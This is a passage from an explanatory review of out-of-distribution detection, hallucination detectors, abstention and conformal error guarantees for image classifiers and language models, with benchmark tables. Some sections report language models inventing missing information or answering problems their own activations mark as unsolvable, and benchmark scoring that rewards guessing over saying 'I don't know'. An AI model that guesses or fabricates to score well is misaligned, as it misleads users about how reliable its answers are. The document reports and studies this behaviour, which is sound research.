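| Unseen subtypes of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful. In the last three rows, every image of a new class counts as a failure, which makes the risk much higher.

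The softmax score does better in the first three rows, where every image has a right answer. Across all their datasets, Jaeger and colleagues found no method that beat the simple softmax baseline over the full range of conditions. OOD scores did best when the new classes came from an entirely different kind of picture, but even then they didn't always beat softmax. On house numbers, the Mahalanobis score did worse than softmax, while another OOD score, the largest logit, did slightly better at 45.2%.

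Some published comparisons may also have underrated the softmax score because of rounding. A confident network often gives its top class a probability so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1, so the score can no longer rank those answers. Jaeger and colleagues found that using standard 32-bit instead of 64-bit numbers lowered the score's AUROC for detecting failures on CIFAR-10 from 0.95 to 0.86. Engineers can avoid most of this loss by computing the probabilities with more digits.

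### What a classifier has no reason to learn

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that better formulas can't solve the problem, because a classifier only has to learn what separates its own classes. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.54. The network has no class for dogs, so it misclassifies every one, and the detector misses nearly as many of these failures as it would by guessing.

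Larger networks learn richer features, but the features of familiar and unfamiliar images still overlap somewhat. To estimate the best possible result, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ImageNet images and images from classes outside ImageNet. A real detector would not have the unfamiliar images to train on. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the AUROC stayed below 0.95.

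This remaining error has been called irreducible. Some limit must exist, because no score computed from the features can separate two images whose features are identical. But the estimate of that limit comes from a linear classifier, which can only draw flat boundaries, so a detector with curved boundaries might do somewhat better.

Only some features help to recognize a given kind of unfamiliar image. When Li, Lu and colleagues kept only the most useful directions in feature space, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. An engineer would have to know what the unfamiliar images will look like to choose the right directions.

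Li, Lu and colleagues also criticize scores based on the classifier's uncertainty. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so high uncertainty about which label applies is reasonable. Uncertainty scores separated these familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Valdenegro-Toro gives a similar example, in which a digit classifier has very high uncertainty on some digits and very low uncertainty on some pictures of clothing. High uncertainty about an ambiguous photograph is less of a problem for detecting failures than for detecting novelty, because the classifier may well choose the wrong label. Low uncertainty about clothing is a problem for both.

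### Limits that do not depend on the classifier

An engineer could set the classifier aside, train a separate model of how probable each input is, and flag the improbable ones. Li, Lu and colleagues object that an input's low probability among familiar inputs does not settle whether it came from somewhere else. Bayes' rule gives the quantity that a detector needs:

P(OOD | x) = π p_out(x) ÷ [π p_out(x) + (1 − π) p_in(x)]

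Here π is the share of inputs that are OOD, p_in(x) measures how probable x is among familiar inputs, and p_out(x) measures how probable it is among OOD inputs. Training data provide information about p_in but not p_out.

In their example, each input is a single number. Familiar values follow a bell curve centered on 0 and OOD values follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses the exact p_in flags values far from 0 in either direction, including −2, which is almost certainly familiar. Its AUROC is 0.86. Treating larger values as more suspicious gives 0.92, but choosing that rule requires knowing where the OOD values lie.

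No detector can catch every kind of OOD input. A detector that accepts 95% of familiar inputs must leave some region of inputs without alarms, and if all the OOD inputs fall in that region, it misses all of them. Any claim that a detector works therefore applies only to particular kinds of OOD input.

Collecting examples of OOD inputs helps only if later OOD inputs resemble them. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to sort images into keyboards, porcupines and "other", using cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "other". The network then correctly labeled bottles and cans as "other", but it did poorly on hamsters and mice. In another experiment, they trained a network to be unsure about a large collection of outliers. This improved the detection of most new classes, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of known classes.

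### Inputs far from anything seen

OOD detection is easiest to justify when none of the system's possible answers could be right. If somebody uploads a holiday photograph to a system that classifies X-rays, every diagnosis is wrong, and the system's accuracy on X-rays doesn't predict how it will behave on the photograph. The evidence from Jaeger and colleagues also favors OOD scores mainly for such images. Engineers can also build an OOD detector before the system has failed, whereas a probe trained to recognize errors needs examples of them.

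A system could use an OOD score to reject inputs of the wrong kind, then a confidence score to find doubtful answers among the rest. Adding the two scores is less promising. Li, Lu and colleagues summed the softmax and Mahalanobis scores, which improved results for some networks on pictures of textures but had no clear advantage on two other sets of unfamiliar images.

### What is unfamiliar to a language model?

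Early tests on text used small models with known training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a program on *Wall Street Journal* articles to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. The softmax score separated words in tweets from words in newspaper text with an AUROC of 0.80. For blog posts, which are closer in style to newspapers, the AUROC was only 0.61, and the program's average confidence on them was 93%.

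Li, Lu and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained here to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples also accepted more than 92% of the examples from two other datasets. This is weaker evidence about failures than it looks, because one of them, SNLI, has the same task and labels. BART may have answered many SNLI examples correctly, and alarms on those would have been false.

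In 2022, Ren, Luo and colleagues connected OOD detection with "selective generation", in which a system withholds text that is likely to be poor. They studied conditional language models, which produce text, such as a translation or a summary, from a given input.

It is hard even to tell which inputs are OOD for today's large language models. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* that developers often keep the training data secret. Even when the data are available, they are too large to process in full, and a small sample could misrepresent them. Most users therefore cannot compute the averages and spreads used in the Mahalanobis score.

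Novelty is a less reliable sign of failure for language models than for image classifiers. A classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" can't label a photo of an airplane correctly, but a language model can write any word, so it may correctly answer a question unlike any in its training data. It may also get a familiar question wrong if a popular misconception appears many times in that data.

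A user can still measure how far an input lies from the data used to fit the monitor. For example, a developer who has trained a probe on medical questions can store the activations for those questions and compute the distance from each new question's activations to the nearest stored ones. A large distance would be a reason to doubt that the probe's test results apply to the new question, but it would not show whether the language model can answer it correctly.

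### Turning OOD scores into hallucination detectors

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues treat each token as a classification, with every token in the vocabulary as a class. They adapt two out-of-distribution (OOD) scores, NCI and fDBD, which need neither extra training nor repeated answers. Both scores measure confidence, so a low value triggers an alarm.

A language model computes a token's logit by multiplying the features z by that token's weight vector w and, in some models, adding an offset. NCI measures how closely the features line up with the weights of the likeliest token:

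NCI = cos(w_top, z − μ) × ‖w_top‖

In the original OOD method, μ is the average of the training features. The other score, fDBD, estimates how far the features would have to move before another token c overtook the likeliest one:

distance to c = (f_top − f_c) ÷ ‖w_top − w_c‖

The detector then works as follows:

1. At each token, it finds the k likeliest alternatives to the top token. The best k was usually 100 or 1,000.
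2. It averages the distances to these alternatives and divides the result by ‖z − μ‖.
3. It averages the values over the whole answer and raises an alarm if the result is below the threshold.

NCI needs no alternatives, so its detector averages the NCI values over the answer. Because nobody outside the developer can compute μ, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues replaced it with the point where all tokens' logits are as close to equal as possible. They could calculate this point from the model's weights alone.

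The table gives the AUROC for wrong answers by Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B on CSQA, which tests common sense, and on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and AQuA.

| Score | Llama, CSQA | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, AQuA | Qwen, CSQA | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| P(True) | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
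| Semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| NCI | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| fDBD | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The fDBD score is the best or joint best in every column, and it adds less than one millisecond to the roughly 32 the Llama model takes per token. It also beat perplexity on the larger Qwen3-32B, with 0.81 against 0.77 on GSM8K and 0.66 against 0.58 on CSQA. SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy used only three sampled answers, but more might not have helped much, since SelfCheckGPT's AUROC on AQuA with Llama was 0.66 with three samples and 0.67 with ten.

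The gains are modest and may not carry over to short answers. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues report that the gains can shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are often a few tokens long. They also left out probes trained on labeled answers, which were the strongest methods in *OpenHalDet*.

It is also doubtful that these scores still measure unfamiliarity. The Llama model adds no offsets to its logits, so the substitute for μ is zero, and NCI reduces to the top token's logit divided by the length of z, a formula with no term for the training data. When Liu, Pourreza and colleagues instead used an average computed from CSQA's training questions, the AUROC on CSQA fell from 0.661 to 0.628, slightly below perplexity's. They did not compare familiar questions with unfamiliar ones. Their results are good evidence that formulas from OOD research can rank a language model's answers by their chance of being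 wrong, but they do not show whether an unfamiliar question makes a wrong answer more likely.

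## When should a system decline to answer, and what does that cost?

An uncertainty score ranks a system's answers, but someone still has to choose the cutoff score at which the system declines to answer. The right cutoff depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. C. K. Chow worked out this trade-off for pattern-recognition systems in 1970, and the same reasoning applies to a language model.

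### The decision rule

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, then:

expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × L

Answering beats abstaining only if this is above zero, which means:

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3, and abstaining scores 0, a system should answer only when its confidence is above 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. A system that answers at 60% confidence can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain.

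| Cost of an error (L) | Answer only above | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Abstaining often has a downside too, because a person has to take over or the user gets no answer. If the system loses A points each time it abstains, the confidence threshold for answering falls to (L − A) ÷ (1 + L). With L = 3 and A = 0.5, the threshold is 0.625, so the system should answer some questions it would otherwise decline.

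The rule needs a calibrated probability, which an engineer can often get by rescaling the score. Alternatively, the engineer can choose a threshold using labeled calibration questions. Phillips and colleagues set a target error rate, such as 10%, and take the loosest threshold that keeps the error rate among the answered calibration questions at or below it.

Setting a target error rate and assigning a penalty to each error can lead to different decisions. Suppose a system has a 95% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 60% chance on each of another 50. If it answers all of them, it will make 22.5 errors on average, which meets a target error rate of 25%. But if a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3, and declining scores 0, the first 50 answers gain 40 points on average and the other 50 lose 30. The system can meet the target while giving answers it should have withheld,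 because the target applies to the average over all its answers.

### Errors among the most trusted answers

Two monitors with the same AUROC can differ widely in the lowest selective risk they allow. Suppose that each ranks 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, from most to least trusted:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 2 wrong, 80 right, 18 wrong | 72 right, 20 wrong, 8 right |
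| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Lowest selective risk | 2.4%, at 82% coverage | 0%, at 72% coverage |

With monitor B, the system can answer 72 questions without an error. With monitor A, its error rate can't get below 2.4%, and a stricter threshold raises it. At 42% coverage, the same two errors are among only 42 answers, so the error rate is 4.8%. The AUROC gives every pair of answers the same weight, while meeting a strict error target depends on the few wrong answers that the monitor rates as most reliable.

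Phillips and colleagues call this kind of limit a "risk floor" and looked for it in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions rewritten without answer options). They compared three entropy-based scores: the average surprisal of the answer's tokens, semantic entropy from ten samples, and a semantic entropy probe.

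On BioASQ, Ministral 8B answered about half of the questions correctly. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.81, but no entropy-based score brought the error rate down to 15% unless the system declined nearly all the questions. When the researchers tuned a threshold to meet a strict error target, the error rate on new questions stayed well above that target.

They then added a probe trained to predict whether the answer would be correct. Among answers with a semantic entropy of zero, the probe often gave the wrong ones higher risk scores. On TriviaQA, the rank correlation between semantic entropy and the probe was only 0.34 to 0.54, so each contained information that the other lacked. They combined the two with a simple classifier (logistic regression).

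For Ministral 8B on BioASQ, the combination had a slightly lower AUROC than semantic entropy alone, 0.791 against 0.811. But its risk–coverage curve was better, with an area of 0.114 between it and the curve of a perfect ranking, compared with 0.132 for semantic entropy. Anyone choosing by AUROC would have picked the worse score for selective prediction.

Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the probe generally helps, but their detailed results support this more clearly for the scores that take little compute than for semantic entropy. The table counts improvements across the 12 combinations of model and question set.

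| Score combined with the correctness probe | Better risk–coverage curve | Error rate closer to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprise | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 11 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Semantic entropy | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

For Llama-3.2-3B, adding the probe to semantic entropy made the curve worse on all three question sets. An engineer who can generate ten samples per question should therefore test the combination on their own model before adopting it. If the system can generate only one answer per question, the probe is probably the better choice.

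Many of these differences are small compared with the noise. Each test set had only 150 questions, so at 20% coverage 30 answers remain, and a single error changes the risk by more than three percentage points. The results on MedicalQA, where the models were right only 17% to 23% of the time, are especially hard to interpret. If a system declined every question, the researchers substituted its error rate without abstention, so missing a target by a wide margin can mean either that the system made too many errors or that it answered nothing. They claim no formal guarantee that a target will hold on new questions, which requires other methods.

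### When the model itself declines

A model can also abstain without a monitor, by writing that it does not know, asking for a missing detail or pointing out a false assumption. Yang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can teach a small model to decline mathematics problems it can't solve. But training fixes one balance between answering and abstaining, whereas a monitor's operator can move the threshold whenever the consequences of an error change.

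*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 language models abstain. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others leave out essential information. For example, an owner whose dog was prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give, but never states the dog's weight. The researchers made unanswerable mathematics and science problems by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary ones.

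The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. This ranged from almost all on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost none on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained at nearly the same average rate. A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so small gaps between models are unreliable.

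An uncertainty score may not help when a question leaves out information needed to answer it. If the question omits a dog's weight and the model assumes the same weight every time, its answers agree and their semantic entropy is low. The user needs the model to flag the missing information, even when its confidence in the arithmetic is high.

### The effect of reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even on mathematics and science, the subjects reasoning training is meant to help with, and they often made up the missing information.

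Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens made its answers to solvable problems more accurate, but its abstention on unsolvable problems stayed the same or got worse. The chains of reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than the final answers. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

The researchers used Tülu 3, a family of open models, to test the training stages one at a time. Training on example answers and then on human preferences mostly increased abstention, except on problems with missing context. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then reduced it. The researchers suspect this happened because the reward depends on a correct final answer. If "I don't know" gets the same reward as a mistake, L is zero and the best policy is always to guess.

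These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and two pairs are too few to show what reasoning training does in general. A developer could also change the reward. In the meantime, developers can use a system prompt that describes when a model should not answer, which increased abstention in both kinds of model without many more refusals of answerable questions.

### Seeing the flaw and answering anyway

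Kirichenko and colleagues' observation about doubts in the reasoning raises the possibility that models recognize a bad question and answer it anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using mathematics problems made unsolvable, for example by removing a key quantity. The prompt instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if information was missing.

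When a problem lacked necessary information, the model sometimes declined to answer. In other responses, it invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem, or repeated the same reasoning until it reached the 10,000-token limit. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the repetitive runs, the model could correctly reply "I don't know" at one of these points.

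They also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and many of the explanations were correct. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the models recognized this themselves, because the request reveals that something is wrong. A linear probe on the activations needs no such request, and by the end of the reasoning it distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems with more than 80% accuracy in most of the models. The probe may have learned some accidental traces of how the problems were altered, but it shows that the activations usually contain enough information for the model to abstain.

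Liu and colleagues then used such a probe as a monitor. When the probe indicates during the reasoning that a problem is unsolvable, the system encourages the model to abstain. The first two columns of figures give the share of unsolvable problems on which the model abstained, and the last two give the share of solvable problems it got right.

| Model | Abstained, before | Abstained, after | Right, before | Right, after |
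|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 61% | 62% | 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 74% | 70% | 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 74% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 78% | 67% | 65% |

The extra caution lowered accuracy on solvable problems by at most 2.5 percentage points. It also reduced computation, because the models stopped sooner. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's average response to unsolvable problems fell from 5,088 tokens to 2,419.

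Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that make the decision. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions without a definite answer, questions about passages that don't contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a document missing. Just before the model writes its first token, they compute:

margin = highest logit of any token that starts an answer − highest logit of any token that starts an abstention

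The model leans toward answering if the margin is zero or more. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. But the models still leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

To find the responsible components, the researchers put an adjustable gate on each attention head and feed-forward block, the two kinds of component in a model's layers. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while pushing all the gates open in one run and closed in another. They counted a component as part of the decision if its gate resisted the push. A median of 5.2% of all components met this test. Those in earlier layers tended to favor answering, while those in later layers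 favored abstaining, but often too weakly to overcome the earlier layers' effect.

Strengthening the components that favor abstention barely changed the number of wrong decisions to answer, even when their output was multiplied by 1,000. A small neural network that reads the activations of all these components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than a rule based on the sign of the margin, and it reduced needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. But the network learned from labeled examples, and tuning a simple threshold on the margin with such examples might have produced some of the same gain.

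Nguyen and colleagues describe the failure as one of control, not knowledge. Their AUROC only partly supports this. It shows that the activations contain information about answerability across the question set as a whole, but that information may be missing on the questions where the model fails.

### Why tests teach models to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace much of this behavior to how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess never scores lower than an abstention and scores higher on average if it has any chance of being right. For example, guessing strangers' birthdays earns about one point per 365 attempts, while answering "I don't know" earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined scored answers this way. The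 tenth, WildBench, could give an abstention partial credit, but possibly less than it gave an answer with invented details.

The paper traces the origin of false answers to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, rather than to bad scoring. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A later stage of training could teach the model to abstain on such facts when it has not learned them, but developers who want high test scores have a reason not to.

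OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports how two of the company's models did on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 questions that each have one indisputable answer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, most of the questions had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate to be included, so error rates on the test are higher than in ordinary use.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
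| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 76% | 54% |

The older o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy but makes nearly three times as many errors. Subtracting just 0.05 points per error would put the newer model ahead. The newer model's results also show that a reasoning model can abstain often, at least when it lacks a fact. It is still poor at judging when to answer, since more than half of its answers were wrong. Even with a penalty of only 1 point per error, it would have scored better by never answering.

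The code guide for a 2026 *Nature* version of the argument, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, describes testing four frontier models on all 4,326 questions with different instructions about abstaining. One simple policy in that work has a model answer twice and abstain if the answers conflict.

Accuracy scores penalize a system for abstaining when two of its answers conflict. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half of the time and otherwise gives one of five wrong answers, each with a 10% chance. Two independent answers are both right 25% of the time, share the same error 5% of the time, and conflict the remaining 70% of the time. Abstaining when they conflict cuts the error rate from 50% to 5%, but it also cuts accuracy from 50% to 25%. If a right answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 point,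 and an abstention scores 0, the average score rises from 0 to 0.2. Abstaining can never raise accuracy, because withholding a wrong answer does not make it right. The system also still gives a wrong answer whenever the model repeats an error.

Kalai and colleagues propose that ordinary benchmarks state a confidence threshold t in the prompt and subtract t ÷ (1 − t) points for each error, which is Chow's rule solved for the penalty. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. (Their 2025 paper gives 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Because the model is told the penalty, an evaluator can check whether it abstains more often as the penalty rises. If a benchmark leaves the penalty unstated, no single balance between answering and abstaining is right, and a comparison partly reflects which model's balance happened to match the evaluator's preference.

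Asking models to guess can help measure what they know. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* adds a prompt that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and tells the model that errors carry no penalty. Every model then attempts the questions, so the score reflects what it knows and depends less on its willingness to answer. Problems arise when developers treat such a score as a measure of reliability or train models to improve it.

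The central claim about scoring follows from the arithmetic, but it is less certain how much of the guessing in current models the claim explains, because developers also train for goals that no leaderboard measures. The best evidence that the incentive matters is Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that rewarding correct answers reduced abstention in Tülu 3. Training can also make the probabilities used in the decision rule less reliable. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning but less so afterward.

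### How current models balance errors and abstentions

AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, does penalize errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, medicine and software. The models get no tools, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. The test produces two main figures besides accuracy:

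net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The second figure is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are false. Consider two invented models that each get 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
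| Right | 90 | 10 |
| Wrong | 5 | 9 |
| Not attempted | 5 | 81 |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 10% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 5% | 47% |
| Net score | 85 | 1 |

Model B has the lower hallucination rate, but nearly half of the answers it gives are wrong. The hallucination rate measures what a model does when it can't give the right answer. To know how far to trust an answer, a user needs the selective risk.

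When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. A model that declined every question would score zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. GPT-5 answered 39% of questions correctly, against 36% for Claude, but had a hallucination rate of 81%.

Scores have since risen a great deal. In the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, even though the company has removed questions that had become too easy. The 12-point difference means that about 12% of all its responses are wrong. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of responses that are not correct, is roughly 57%. Of the questions it attempts, it gets about 13% wrong.

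Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so Argon is wrong on at most about 4% of all questions, whatever its accuracy. But it must also give fewer right answers than Fable. No model has a higher net score than Fable's 67, and with so few errors, Argon would exceed that score if its accuracy were above about 68%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, which illustrates that a low rate does not require much knowledge.

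In Anthropic's earlier models, too, accuracy and caution have not always improved together. *Behold Mythos!*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, reported at the release of Claude Fable 5 that the model ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but only 15th for avoiding hallucinations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, without tools, the model abstains less often on factual questions than Mythos 5 does. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. If that score is right answers minus wrong ones, the additional wrong answers slightly outnumbered the additional right ones.

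Which model is better depends on the penalty for an error. The net score sets the penalty at 1 point, so it suits users who would want an answer with a 51% chance of being right. If the penalty is 3 points, Fable 5.2's score falls from 67 to about 43, and Argon would overtake it with an accuracy above roughly 49%. If the penalty is 9 points, Fable's score is about −29, worse than declining every question, and Argon would beat it with an accuracy of only about 5%. These figures assume that neither model changes its behavior. The AA-Omniscience prompt includes an instruction to be cautious but no stated penalty, so Fable might abstain more if the prompt specified a 9-point penalty.

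## Can the error rate be guaranteed?

A threshold that keeps errors below 10% on the calibration questions may allow more errors on new ones, because the calibration set is only a sample. Two main methods account for this. One computes an upper limit on the selective risk that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. The other, conformal prediction, relies on where a new score is likely to rank among the calibration scores. Neither method makes a monitor better at ranking answers, so a system whose scores rank answers poorly has to withhold more of them to meet the same target.

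### Bounding the error rate among answers

Suppose a system answers m labeled calibration questions and gets k of them wrong. The upper limit b is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur with a probability of only δ:

Σ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ, summing over j = 0 to k

C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of m. If the system made no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ᵐ = δ. To claim an error rate under 1% with 95% confidence, m must be large enough that 0.99ᵐ is at most 0.05, which takes 299 answers without a single error. Each error raises the number:

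| Errors found | Answers needed for "under 1%" at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

Only answers that the system accepts count toward these totals, so if it declines half of the questions, somebody has to label about twice as many.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used this limit to choose a threshold. Testing several thresholds makes it more likely that one will look safe by chance, so they divided δ by the number tested. Their search tested 13 thresholds on 5,000 calibration examples, which raises the number of error-free answers required from 299 to 554. For an image classifier that was wrong on about 6.5% of CIFAR-10, they set a target error rate of 1% at 99.9% confidence. The system then answered 79% of new images and was wrong on 0.92% of those.

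Their search assumes that a stricter threshold lowers the error rate. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, object that this is not always true, so the search may not find a threshold that meets the target. In that case, the limit the search reports is still valid but may be higher than the user wanted.

To meet some error targets, a system must abstain often even if its monitor withholds only wrong answers. If a model is wrong on a share μ of all questions, and at most a share α of the given answers may be wrong, the system must abstain on at least (μ − α) ÷ (1 − α) of the questions. With 40% errors and a target of 10%, that is a third of the questions. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested 716 combinations of open model, dataset, score and error target, with targets of up to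 20%. The best of three bounding methods certified only 80 of them at 90% confidence, though none of the 80 exceeded its target on the test data. The models did not need to abstain when extracting data into a fixed format, where their average error was about 3%. On a set of search questions where the models were wrong 80% of the time, no method could certify even the 20% target.

### The conformal rule

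Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered conformal prediction in the 1990s. It starts with a score for how badly a possible answer fits the question, such as one minus the probability that the model gives it. An engineer computes this score for the right answer to each of n calibration questions. For an error level α, the threshold is the

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration scores and an error level of 10%, this is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new question, the system keeps every answer that scores at or below the threshold.

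The reasoning depends only on ranks. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The system keeps the right answer if that score is among the lowest 90, which has a 90% chance of happening.

If the threshold is 0.85, the system keeps every option the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. It can answer if one option remains and abstain if several do. But the 10% error level applies to all questions together, including those on which the system abstains. Suppose one option remains on 40% of the questions, and all the errors occur on those questions. Then 25% of the answers the user receives are wrong.

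The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets that the engineer could have collected. With 99 scores and no ties, the true error rate for one particular set varies around 10% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. An average guarantee is weaker than one that holds for a particular set, but it needs fewer labels. For an error level of 1%, 99 calibration scores are enough, and the threshold is the largest of them.

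### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applied a version of this idea to Google's Gemini Pro. The model wrote a main answer and ten others, then judged how many of the ten agreed with the main one. The system abstained if too few did. It used the loosest threshold that satisfied:

(wrong answers given on calibration questions + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 calibration questions and an error level of 10%, the system may give at most nine wrong answers. The proof works because a stricter threshold can never increase the number of wrong answers. The drawback is that the guarantee covers wrong answers as a share of all questions, not of the answers given.

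The difference affected their results on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place. The table shows averages for a 10% error level and 3,200 calibration questions. The last column follows from the other two.

| Score | Wrong, out of all questions | Abstained | Wrong, out of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between answers | 6.5% | 11.2% | 7.3% |
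| Log-probability of the answer | 8.4% | 21.9% | 10.8% |

The system met the guarantee with both scores, but more than 10% of the answers it gave using log-probability were wrong. The labels are also uncertain, because the model itself judged whether its answers matched the references. After checking 100 answers by hand, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues estimated that the true error rates could be up to five percentage points higher.

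Later methods target the selective risk directly. *COIN* (2025) sets its threshold with upper confidence limits, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) instead assigns a loss of 1 − α to each wrong answer given and −α to each right one, where α is the target error rate. If α is 15%, a wrong answer adds 0.85 and a right one subtracts 0.15, so 17 right answers offset three wrong ones. The threshold must keep the average loss at or below zero, with a small safety margin.

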